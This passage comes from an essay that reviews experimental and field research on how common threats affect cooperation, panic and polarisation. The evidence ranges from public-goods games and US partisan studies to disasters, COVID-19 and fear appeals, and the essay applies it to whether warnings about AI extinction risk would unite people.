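Players also gave more when the danger looked greater, by about 2.4% of their money for every 10-point rise in the perceived threat. The extra cooperation against rivals was largest when the threat was low and seemed to disappear when it was high, although the evidence for this decline was marginal (p = 0.057). Barclay and Benard suggest that when failure is nearly certain, people no longer care what causes it.

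The median estimates from the AI Impacts surveys are at the low end of this scale. If the laboratory pattern carries over, people cooperate least against an impersonal danger at these levels, and a government or campaigner gains most by naming a rival. A 10% chance of losing control of AI might then motivate people less than a 10% chance of losing an AI race to China.

The rivals in this experiment existed only in the instructions, and the extra cooperation was between members of the same group. Such cooperation helps a group against an opponent, but not when the group needs the opponent to cooperate. If American politicians unite because they fear China, the United States and China will probably find it harder to reach an agreement on AI.

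Before contributing, each player in the experiment could also pay up to 10 lab dollars to make the announced risk look higher or lower than it was. On average, players made it look higher. Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, had already found in three studies that players in privileged positions exaggerated the risk more. In the 2020 experiment, the player with the larger allowance exaggerated more than the others only when the threat came from rival firms.

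The high-ranking players spent about 1.50 lab dollars a round on exaggeration, which drew another 1.80 from the other two members. The exaggerator got back only 0.90 of that through the fund. Exaggeration could still benefit the exaggerator, because the extra contributions made failure less likely and left the others with less money to challenge for the top position. The experiment therefore gives listeners some reason to ask what a chief executive gains by warning about a dangerous competitor, though the executive may also be right.

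A threat can lead people to cooperate even when it doesn't come from an enemy. In the experiment reported in *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three decided how much to give to a public good while under threat of electric shocks. They free-rode less than people under no threat, and their groups cooperated for longer. Exploratory analysis suggested that the people who cooperated more under threat were mainly those already inclined to cooperate, so a threat may do little to change people who are not. The experiment also did not test groups that were already divided.

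### Who feels threatened, and what is scarce

An outside threat can reduce cooperation as well as increase it. Weisel and Zultan (2021) argue in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* that people help their group when they think it is in danger, but act in their own interest when they think the threat is to them personally.

The evidence comes from a game between two groups of three, in which a contribution benefits the player's own group and costs the other group money. In the comparison game, contributions benefit the player's own group without affecting anyone else. Players have the same private incentive to hold back in both games. In the original experiment, by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, players contributed 54.7% of the time when there was a rival group and 27.2% when there wasn't.

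Weisel and Zultan then rewrote the instructions without changing the payoffs. In the usual version, players' earnings depend on how their group's total compares with the other group's. In the new version, each contribution by a member of the other group reduces the individual player's earnings. With this wording, conflict now cut contributions from 61% to 31%. In a later experiment where groups could chat, the groups that cooperated more had talked more about helping their own members. Talk of harming or beating the other side had no such relationship with cooperation.

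The threat-of-shock result doesn't fully fit this pattern, since a shock hurts one person at a time, but the participants may have seen it as a threat they faced together. Extinction would threaten every individual and every group at once, so a campaigner can describe it as a personal threat or a shared one. On this evidence, "we could all lose everything" is more likely to produce cooperation than "you and your family could die".

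Most of these experiments measure cooperation within a group. In *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?*, Miao, Liu and colleagues studied cooperation between groups, which is closer to what a treaty requires. In two studies using the threat of pandemics and one using earthquakes, a common threat made people more willing to cooperate with another group when they thought resources were plentiful, for instance in controlling outbreaks or building public medical systems. The effect weakened when they thought resources were scarce, but it did not turn into hostility. Scarcity therefore appears to reduce the benefit of a common threat without making the threat harmful.

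This finding supports the third premise more directly than most, since the threat was natural and people cooperated across group lines. But many governments treat advanced computer chips as scarce, and a lead in AI as something only one side can hold. A common threat would presumably unite them less than it united people who thought there was enough for everyone.

### External threats and American political parties

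Political parties are a harder test than groups formed in a laboratory, because members of opposing parties already distrust each other. Many scholars and commentators think the Soviet Union kept American polarisation down by giving both parties a common enemy. The timing fits, but the end of the Cold War also coincided with major changes in American politics, including southern states' shift to the Republicans, so individual crises provide a better test.

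Foreign countries triggered 71 security crises for the United States between 1873 and 2015. If such crises unite politicians, Republicans and Democrats in Congress should describe the country responsible in more similar terms, and computer predictions of a speaker's party from a speech should become less accurate. Across the whole period, the effect is small and inconsistent. Speeches were somewhat less partisan during a few crises before 1940, but recent crises have, if anything, coincided with slightly more partisan language.

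Among the public, crises have a clearer but short-lived effect. In 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of this narrowing had disappeared and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Domestic politics mattered much more. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations wider when polarisation in Congress was one standard deviation higher. Even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the gap reached a record within two years.

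Whether a threat unites people also depends on who warns them about it. In a survey experiment in June 2019, 2,500 American adults read either nothing or a short report, based on a real intelligence assessment, about the threat from China. Compared with the gap among people who read nothing, the gap between Republicans and Democrats over how threatening China was shrank to about a third when the report was attributed to "nonpartisan experts". It roughly doubled when the same points were attributed to the Trump administration, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not.

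The China report did not make people like the other party more. The thermometer gap fell by one to three points out of 100, which could easily be chance. People can therefore come to agree about a danger without disliking each other less. That agreement may be enough for a treaty, but a warning about extinction is likely to stop producing agreement once people associate it with one party's leader.

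#### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Two other experiments support opposite conclusions. Kaiser and Seier recruited 1,403 American partisans online in May 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One group read about the invasion and the threat it posed to American interests, a second read about the parties' disagreement over President Biden's response, and a control group read about raindrops on car windscreens.

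In the control group, the average thermometer gap was 51.4 degrees. Reading about the invasion reduced it by 2.9 degrees. This result is fragile because it was significant only after adjusting for people's background and political attitudes, and only on a one-sided test (p = 0.034), which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. Kaiser and Seier had also chosen their sample size to detect an effect nearly twice as large.

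Participants then played a game in which two people earn money only if they choose the same option. Option A pays the first player 35 cents and the second 5 cents, while option B pays them 15 and 35. The first player can give up 20 cents to raise the pair's total earnings. In the control group, about 40% of first players chose B, and reading about the invasion raised the share by roughly 6.5 percentage points.

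Cooperation increased by about the same amount whether the partner was from the player's own party or the other one. People became more willing to compromise in general but still favoured their own side about as much as before, so weaker partisanship doesn't explain the increase. In an exploratory breakdown, all of the change came from Republicans, whose thermometer gap fell by 6.2 degrees.

#### The killing of Qassim Suleimani

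Jahani and colleagues tested the same idea between October 2019 and January 2020 with 1,670 Republicans and Democrats. Participants read a Reuters article about prehistoric drawings, about Fourth of July celebrations, or about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against American interests. They then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had a college education, with extra pay for accuracy. A computer program posing as a member of the other party gave an answer about 50 percentage points away from theirs. Participants could then revise their estimates.

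Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less toward the supposed Democrat than those who had read about the drawings (p < 0.01). Democrats showed no significant change. The patriotic article did not produce a backlash, so the reminder of being American probably did not cause the effect by itself.

On 3 January 2020, while the experiment was running, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, and many people feared war. Republicans who took part after that date were less influenced by the supposed Democrat than those who took part earlier, whichever article they read (p < 0.01). This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because people who joined in January may have differed in other ways from those who joined in autumn.

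In an exit survey, Republicans who had read about the enemy identified more strongly as American but no more strongly with Democrats. Jahani and colleagues infer that the threat had brought to mind a version of American identity that left Democrats out. If so, the common ingroup mechanism worked as described, but it strengthened a group that did not include the rivals.

#### Why the results conflict

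Both experiments found an effect only among Republicans, but the effects were in opposite directions. Kaiser and Seier suggest that Republicans may have had more room to rally in 2022 because a Democrat was president. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Republican was president in 2020 and the common-enemy article did not make Democrats any more open to Republicans.

The more convincing explanation is that the parties agreed about the enemy when it was Russia but not when it was Iran. In spring 2022, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans approved of strict sanctions on Russia. In January 2020, prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning an Iranian general. If people suspect their opponents of sympathising with an enemy, they will think worse of those opponents as the enemy seems more dangerous.

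People who read about the parties' disagreement over Ukraine reacted no differently from those who read only about the invasion, which seems to count against this explanation. But the article on the disagreement was about how well Biden was handling the crisis, and readers could argue about that while still agreeing that Russia was the aggressor. Disagreement over the response may weaken a threat's unifying effect much less than disagreement over who or what the threat is.

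The two experiments also measured different things. A person may like the other party slightly more and still refuse to trust its members' guesses about immigration, especially when a guess is 50 points away from their own. And with effects this small, some of the disagreement between the two results may be chance.

If a common danger unites people only when they agree about it, AI is less likely to do so. Researchers disagree about whether the danger is serious, and people who think it is disagree about whether it comes from the technology itself, the companies or a foreign government.

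### How a common threat can deepen a division

*Facing Common Threats in a Polarized Environment* presents a mathematical model in which a common threat can push two groups further apart, even if both have the same underlying preferences. People in the model form their views partly from their own preferences and partly by learning from others, and disagreement and dislike reinforce each other. The threat can deepen the division when the groups start out polarised and people rely heavily on social learning. When initial polarisation is lower, the groups can reach consensus on the threat.

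A much simpler model can show the mechanism. Suppose the members of two parties would support the same level of action against a threat if they used only their own judgement. In each round, people give a weight s to social influence and 1 − s to their own judgement. The social influence is their own party's current position, pushed away from the other party's position by a fraction d of the gap between them, where d represents dislike of the other party. Each round then multiplies the gap by s(1 + 2d).

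If people give 80% of the weight to social influence, the gap grows whenever d is above 0.125. With d at 0.2, a gap of 10 percentage points grows to almost 18 after five rounds. If the same people judged more for themselves and gave social influence 50% of the weight, the gap would shrink to less than 2 points, even with the same danger and dislike.

Few people can check an extinction estimate, so most have to rely on someone they trust. That puts AI risk near the unfavourable end of the model, at least in a country where party supporters rate each other as coldly as they do in the United States. More public argument about the exact probability wouldn't change this much, since it would give people little they could verify.

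In the simple model, two parties that start with exactly the same view continue to agree, however much they dislike each other. But when s(1 + 2d) is above 1, any small difference between them grows. A warning could therefore have support from both parties for years and then divide them soon after a prominent politician takes it up or ridicules it.

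## How people behave in real disasters and pandemics

Continuous research on how people behave in disasters began in the early 1950s, when the American military wanted to know how civilians would react to a nuclear or biological attack, according to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*. Researchers could not stage such an attack, so they interviewed survivors of ordinary disasters. They conducted about 16,000 interviews on 144 disasters, Science Norway reports. Extinction-risk estimates raise the same problem of predicting how people will respond to a catastrophe nobody has seen.

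### Panic, looting and mutual aid

Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, drew on two decades of field research and found that panic was rare, although many people expect disasters to cause panic, looting and helplessness. They define panic as flight without any regard for others, which excludes most cases of people running away. One of them had studied panic for twenty years and could cite only a handful of clear civilian cases that involved more than a few dozen people. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92% of family members left together.

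People also seem to panic only when they see an escape route that may soon close. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, notes that people trapped in sunken submarines or collapsed mines do not panic, because they see no way out. People would have no way out of extinction either, so a warning about it seems unlikely to cause panic in this sense.

Survivors usually start helping each other before any agency arrives. After a tornado hit the Flint area of Michigan in 1953, victims and people living nearby got at least two-thirds of the 927 casualties to hospital within four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations. In another disaster, 43% of the men in the stricken area searched for missing people during the first six hours. More than half of the search and rescue work was for people other than the men's relatives and close friends.

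Looting after disasters is mostly a rumour. In 1952 a tornado destroyed the homes of about 1,000 of the 1,200 people in an Arkansas town, and researchers interviewed a random sample of residents there and in nearby areas. While 58% had heard of thefts from other people, only 9% thought looters had taken anything from their own household. A third of that 9% wondered whether the wind had taken it. The researchers could verify two major thefts, of a cash register and a piano. New Orleans police recorded 425 burglaries in the month Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, down from 617 in the same month of 1964. The Arkansas interviews are better evidence than the police figures, because people who have just lost their homes may not report a burglary.

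Journalists have helped sustain the idea of mass panic. A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictional news report about a nuclear accident that sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Quarantelli describes a later survey which found that less than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast, less than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

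This evidence suggests that people warned of a danger are much more likely to do nothing than to panic, which weakens one reason for keeping a frightening estimate private. Before Hurricane Carla hit Texas and Louisiana, officials ran an intensive warning campaign, and 52% of residents had more than four days' notice. Over half a million people left, which was unprecedented, but most residents stayed in their own areas and about 35% stayed at home. In a New England city that two hurricanes hit in quick succession, only 4% of residents evacuated each time. Many people stayed even though hurricanes are familiar and the official advice on how to escape one is simple. These cases count against the second premise of the argument for publishing estimates, that people who perceive a greater risk act to reduce it.

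### Why people help, and for how long

Charles Fritz, one of the field's founders, asked why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions" in *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), which he had written in 1961. Matthewman and Uekusa (2021), in *Theorizing disaster communitas*, find five main answers in the literature:

- The damage is public, and suffering together creates a bond between survivors.
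- Official help often arrives late or in the wrong place, so people have to rely on each other.
- Helping gives people a sense of control and helps them make sense of what has happened.
- Nobody in the community is to blame for a natural hazard.
- People are generally disposed to help.

Quarantelli and Dynes add that survivors can see at once what needs doing. Almost anyone can clear debris or take in a neighbour, and the result is immediate. Differences of class and race also matter less for a while.

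*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* summarises a survey of 1,240 survivors of Chile's 2010 earthquake and tsunami. People more exposed to the disaster felt a stronger sense of common fate, and those who felt this identified more with other survivors. Identifying with other survivors predicted giving support, but a sense of common fate had no direct link to helping. This fits the theory of common identity that psychologists tested in experiments on common threats. A shared danger may therefore do little to make people help each other unless it also makes them feel that they belong to one group. However, the survey took place at one point in time, so some survivors may have come to identify with the group because they had helped.

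The group that forms in this way usually excludes some people. Quarantelli and Dynes found that survivors often judged outside relief agencies harshly, however well the agencies performed, because their staff had not shared the suffering. Some people inside the disaster area also get less help than others. In the Chicago heatwave of 1995, the death rate in North Lawndale was ten times that in neighbouring South Lawndale, though the two areas had similar poverty levels. Matthewman and Uekusa attribute the difference to social life. South Lawndale had busy streets and shops where older people could cool off and neighbours would notice them, while many people in North Lawndale lived alone and were afraid to go out.

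Solidarity after a disaster rarely lasts. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that volunteering in the United States doubled after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only for about two weeks. After floods in Piura, Peru, in 2017, the support that mothers in one study received from groups and individuals fell steadily over the next year, while their trust and sense of belonging rose, according to *Post-traumatic stress disorder, food insecurity, and social capital*. Trust in neighbours can apparently outlast the practical help they give, although the first round of the study had only 21 participants.

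Weisel and Zultan attribute part of the decline to a change in who people think is under threat. They cite a study in which people who had seen a cyclone harm others became more generous in a laboratory game, while people whose own property it had damaged became less generous. In another study, local firms gave more to charity after small disasters and less after major ones. If this pattern extends to still larger disasters, the people hit by the most severe ones would be the least generous.

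Conflict also returns when people start to assign blame and distribute relief. Ide (2019), in *Natural Disasters and Political Violence*, identifies the distribution of aid as a frequent source of grievance, especially when one ethnic or political group thinks another has received more. In 1970 a cyclone killed about 300,000 people in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The government in West Pakistan did little to help, and the resulting anger strengthened the independence movement. The early American studies concentrated on the first days after disasters in fairly rich communities that were not at war, so they missed most of this conflict. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* therefore advises caution in applying their findings to other countries.

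### Elite panic

The belief that ordinary people panic can do damage even if it is false. Sociologists use the term "elite panic" for what happens when officials and other powerful people expect disorder and act on that expectation. The writer Rebecca Solnit credits the term to Caron Chess and Lee Clarke in an interview quoted in Schneier's *Elite Panic*. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess argue that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They rely on examples, partly from their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, and do not measure how often this happens. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

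Quarantelli and Dynes pointed out in 1971 that officials who fear panic have a reason to delay a warning until the last minute. Such officials also tend to assign too many people to security and to hand decisions to outsiders who think in terms of command and control. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

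Fear of disorder can also lead people to kill. In disasters from the 1906 San Francisco earthquake to the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, people who believed they were protecting public order killed innocent people they took for criminals, according to an extract from Solnit in Facing History and Ourselves' *Who We Are, Or Could Be, in Times of Crisis*.

Some governments seem to use repression after disasters to protect their own power. After an earthquake in Cairo in 1992, Islamic groups delivered aid faster than the state did. The government froze their funds and arrested their members, apparently to stop them from winning support. Ide cites large cross-national studies that found state repression generally increases after natural disasters.

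Elite panic is a bigger problem for the argument about extinction than public panic. Most advocates of an AI treaty are trying to persuade governments. A government that accepts a high estimate of extinction risk but overestimates the danger of public alarm might keep the information secret or restrict protest. Either response would make it harder for citizens or a rival government to know what that government was really doing.

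### Natural disasters and civil war

Sociologists usually study people inside the disaster area soon after the event. Political scientists have studied whole countries over a longer period, and they disagree about what happens.

Nel and Righarts's *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (2008) analysed 187 political units from 1950 to 2000 and found that disasters raised the risk of violent civil conflict in both the short and medium term. A unit with one disaster was 30% more likely to have such a conflict than a unit with none, according to Disaster Prevention and Management's *Disasters may lead to civil war* (2009). This increase is relative, so a 2% risk would become 2.6%. The effect appeared in low- and middle-income countries with considerable inequality, slow growth and governments that were neither fully democratic nor fully authoritarian.

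Slettebak (2012), in *Don't Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict*, found instead that countries affected by storms, floods, droughts and similar disasters had a lower risk of civil war. He tested this by adding such disasters to an established statistical model of civil war. He warns that blaming the weather for conflict can draw attention away from poor governance and poverty.

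Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Nel and Righarts included earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and epidemics, which Slettebak left out. That can't explain all of it, because Nel and Righarts also found a high risk after sudden climate-related disasters. Poor and badly governed countries tend to suffer both more disaster deaths and more wars, so a study's result probably depends a lot on how well its model separates the effect of a disaster from earlier conditions. Other studies have found no link, and more recent ones tend to find a small increase in risk that depends heavily on circumstances.

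Slettebak thinks community spirit among survivors may explain part of his result. Another possible explanation, mentioned by Science Norway, is that fighting is too tiring in the chaos after a disaster. If people postpone a war only because the roads are flooded, the delay is not evidence that they have reconciled.

The sociologists' and political scientists' findings may be more compatible than they look. Ide describes research finding that sudden disasters raise the risk of civil unrest, with a stronger effect outside the disaster area. Governments may move soldiers and money to the stricken region, leaving other places less secure. Survivors can therefore help each other while the country as a whole becomes less stable.

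Even a well-studied case can be hard to interpret. Syria had a severe drought from 2007 to 2009, and at least 300,000 people moved from farming areas to cities. Some researchers argue that the government's failure to support these migrants contributed to the 2011 uprising. Others reply that bad policy had caused the agricultural crisis and that the migrants hardly took part in the early protests.

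There are similar difficulties with the evidence on terrorism. After the 2010 floods in Pakistan, radical Islamist movements gave out relief effectively, and Ide reports that this made it easier for them to attract members and supporters. People who have lost their homes and savings may be easier to recruit, and a weakened state is less able to stop the recruiters. But a movement that gains supporters does not necessarily carry out more attacks. And unlike a flood that has already happened, an extinction-risk estimate destroys nobody's livelihood, so it could not create recruits this way, though it might give someone a motive.

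### Aceh, Sri Lanka and disaster diplomacy

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 struck two places with long-running separatist conflicts. In one of them, the Indonesian province of Aceh, the government and the rebels reached a lasting peace agreement within a year. After the tsunami, Indonesians elsewhere felt more solidarity with the province, large sums of aid arrived, and foreign governments pressed both sides to settle.

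In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers had a ceasefire when the 2004 tsunami hit, but they quarrelled over who would control the aid and were back at war by 2006. Regions that received more reconstruction money had more violence in the following years. Ide suggests this was partly because the Tigers had a reason to capture those regions and take the money. The authorities also stopped some fishermen from rebuilding their villages on the coast and gave the land to tourism developers.

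Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but in Aceh peace negotiations were already under way when the tsunami struck, and it sped them up. Ilan Kelman, who has studied many such cases under the name "disaster diplomacy", concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy that already has some other basis but rarely start it. Aid also caused problems for the peace process in Aceh, because tsunami victims received generous help while survivors of the civil war, including former fighters, received very little.

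Kelman's conclusion, applied to AI, suggests that a serious accident would help rival governments cooperate most if they already had a draft agreement to sign. Without one, they might mainly blame each other for the accident.

### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent test of whether a shared threat unites people, because it threatened people in every country and lasted for years. At first it produced the solidarity that disaster researchers would have expected. In March 2020 the British government asked for 250,000 volunteers to help older people, people in isolation and medical staff, and more than 750,000 came forward.

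Neighbours also organised their own mutual aid groups. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* describes two explanations for this solidarity: people draw on existing ties, or the emergency creates new ones. The difference matters for rivals because they have few friendly ties to draw on. Much of the early research on these groups emphasised existing networks and trust, which suggests that the pandemic mostly strengthened cooperation where it was already fairly easy.

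Communities like these mutual aid groups typically run out of energy or resources, and state intervention often undermines them, according to *How participation in Covid‐19 mutual aid groups affects subjective well‐being*. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* is more encouraging, since it links a sense of shared fate to lasting cooperation. The link is a correlation, however, and cooperative people may be quicker to feel that they share a fate with others.

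Approval of many governments rose in the first weeks of the pandemic and later fell back. In the United States, Democrats soon became more likely than Republicans to wear masks and, once vaccines existed, to get vaccinated. The two parties' leaders described the virus differently. Even while it was killing thousands of Americans a week, the parties did not agree on how to respond, though this doesn't prove that the pandemic increased affective polarisation.

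Cooperation between states was uneven. Scientists shared the genetic sequence of the virus within weeks, and companies in several countries used it to develop vaccines in under a year. But doses, unlike the sequence, were limited, and in early 2021 sending them abroad left fewer for voters at home. Wealthy governments bought most of the first doses for their own people, while COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, struggled to get supplies. This resembles the experimental finding that a common threat does less to unite groups when resources are scarce.

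The Covid-19 pandemic, which caused seven million recorded deaths, led members of the World Health Organization to adopt a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left the most contested part, the terms for sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, to further talks. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, did not join.

In one respect, countries may find it harder to cooperate in a pandemic than against an extinction risk, because a rich country could vaccinate its own population first and end up safer than its neighbours.

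### From disasters to forecasts

Most of this solidarity appears when a disaster is visible, local and already happening. An extinction-risk estimate is a disputed forecast. People would have to cooperate at the warning stage, and at that stage most residents in the path of Hurricane Carla stayed where they were. Most people also have no obvious way to act on an estimate, whereas in a flood they can fill sandbags.

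Slow contamination by toxic chemicals is a closer comparison for AI. Victims can't see the poison and may not know for years whether it has harmed them, and companies and officials dispute who is responsible. Matthewman and Uekusa describe how such events can create "corrosive communities", in which lawsuits, victim-blaming and distrust of institutions weaken social bonds. The danger from AI is also hard to perceive, experts disagree about it, and there are identifiable companies to blame. Division is not inevitable, since some communities have coped well with contamination when they were motivated and organised. But people facing such a danger lack several of the things that usually bring disaster survivors together.

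The spring of 2020 is the best counterexample. Millions of people stayed at home before anyone they knew was ill, largely because of forecasts, and many did so to protect strangers. But they had also seen film of overcrowded hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy, which showed them what was forecast for their own cities. People could not see an example of human extinction in advance. Smaller AI accidents might give them some idea of the danger, but the research on contamination suggests that they would also spend a good deal of time arguing over who caused the accidents.

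## What fear does to individuals

People who take a warning of extinction seriously may try to reduce the danger, or they may decide it is hopeless and stop thinking about it. They may also grow more attached to their own nation, party or religion and more hostile to outsiders. The second premise of the case for publishing extinction estimates is that frightened people will act. That premise fails if they mostly resign themselves. If they mostly defend their own group, they may act vigorously against each other.

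Psychologists have studied all of these reactions, usually by showing people a frightening message and questioning them the same day. These experiments therefore measure short-lived alarm, and a settled belief that the end is near may affect people quite differently. Unlike researchers who study real disasters, the experimenters can choose at random who sees the warning, so they can attribute later differences to it.

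### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by describing what will happen to them if they don't change. Early theorists expected an inverted U, in which moderate fear motivates people but extreme fear drives them away. Later theorists proposed that people respond to a threat in two separate ways, by controlling the danger or by controlling their fear. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* recounts how Witte combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model.

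In Witte's model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge whether an available action would reduce the danger and whether they are able to take it (efficacy). People who believe they can reduce the danger do what the message recommends, while those who feel helpless try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* also describes reactance, in which people resist a message because they feel pushed.

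An extinction estimate gives people only half of what this model requires. A vaccination campaign describes a disease and offers a vaccine, but someone who reads that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity learns only that the threat is serious, not what would reduce it or how they could help. An action that cut the risk by one in a billion would save an expected eight lives, but it would probably feel useless to the person who took it.

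People who do feel effective may disagree about what works. A voter might write to a politician, while a wealthy founder might start a rival laboratory. Both would count as controlling the danger, so the model can't predict whether their actions will help people cooperate.

#### The pooled evidence

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The outcome was an average of whichever attitudes, intentions and behaviours each experiment had measured. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

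| Comparison | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

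An effect of 0.29 means the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to what it recommended than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked about twice as well when they included a statement about efficacy, but had some effect without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. On these figures, an extinction warning without any advice should still make people slightly more willing to act.

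*Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, is less favourable. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Just six qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31).

The two results may be compatible, because leaving out advice doesn't always make people feel helpless. Smokers who see a frightening advertisement already know they could stop smoking. Most people who read about extinction from AI don't know of anything comparable they could do, so they are probably closer to the low-efficacy groups in the stricter analysis.

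Messages that depicted a lot of fear worked no better than those that depicted a moderate amount. Campaigners might therefore gain little by replacing a 10% estimate with a 50% one, since a 10% chance of extinction is already alarming. But the confidence interval is wide, and the experiments varied how frightening the messages were rather than a stated probability.

The difference between one-time and repeated actions also matters for AI. Signing a petition takes a minute, but a company that agrees to hold back on AI development has to do so for years despite the temptation to keep up with competitors.

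Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility improved all three. A breast cancer leaflet in one of the experiments stressed susceptibility by telling each reader that she ran the risk herself. Warnings of extinction are about as severe as a message can be, but they usually describe what will happen to humanity, so a reader may not feel personally addressed.

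Making the warning more personal could reduce cooperation, since Weisel and Zultan found that people cooperate more when a threat is to their group than when it is to them as individuals. Campaigners might therefore have to choose between a personal message that prompts people to act and a collective one that encourages them to cooperate.

The effect of a threatening message may depend on whom it threatens. In a 1965 experiment included in the pooled data, the effect on attitudes was −0.52 when the message threatened the listener, 0.84 when it threatened the listener's family and 0.01 when it threatened the nation. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

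#### From health to extinction

About four-fifths of the samples in the meta-analysis concerned health, and people who get vaccinated or stop smoking receive much of the benefit themselves. Fear appeals would presumably work less well at getting people to campaign against dangerous AI, because campaigners face a collective action problem.

In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcomes on the day people saw the message. Attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

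It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from fear. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, noted that the studies did not necessarily compare frightened people with calm ones, according to an American Psychological Association press release that Medical Xpress republished as *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She recommended against relying on fear alone and thought teaching people the skills they need would work better in most contexts. Other psychologists think fear appeals work only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

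### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than smoking is, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about reducing emissions.

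Finally, people could do a task to have real trees planted. On each of up to eight pages, they searched for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for every page a person completed. Because the task was tedious, it tested commitment better than a survey question would.

One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. It raised willingness to share a climate fact by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but people who saw the messages completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. The largest gains in belief (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%) were small and came from other interventions. No intervention increased tree planting.

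People shared more but made less effort, which suggests resignation. Vlasceanu and colleagues propose that people who had just read about an enormous problem may have felt that planting a few trees was futile. This fits Witte's model, because the messages made the threat more vivid without showing that anything people could do would help.

The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, some of the reductions remained, while five other interventions, none of them gloomy messages, now appeared to increase planting.

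People don't seem to have treated sharing as a substitute for effort. In every condition of the experiment, those willing to share planted more trees than those who were not.

One intervention told people about effective collective action, which should have led them to act if a low sense of efficacy was holding them back. It increased belief in climate change and support for climate policy, but it didn't get people to plant more trees than the control group. Telling people that joint action works may persuade them that somebody should act without making them do more themselves.

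The gloomy messages also appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 0–100 scale. The average was almost 86, so these people were a minority. Belief that AI threatens human survival is probably much less widespread, so a gloomy campaign about it would reach more doubters. This comparison is rough, because the researchers estimated most people's initial belief statistically rather than asking them beforehand.

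These results suggest that people may share a frightening extinction estimate more than a reassuring one, but may not work any harder to prevent the danger. Even personal numbers may not be enough to motivate people. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of climate interventions, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this method.

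Experts' intuitions about what will motivate people also seem unreliable. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for American participants. Neither group predicted the effect on tree planting accurately, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that no intervention would work. Confident claims that a 10% estimate will motivate people to act, or paralyse them, deserve similar caution.

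### Persuading people about AI

Many critics of AI extinction warnings argue that fear of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. People who worry about those harms are potential allies in any campaign to regulate AI, but they may become opponents if they think extinction is crowding out their concerns.

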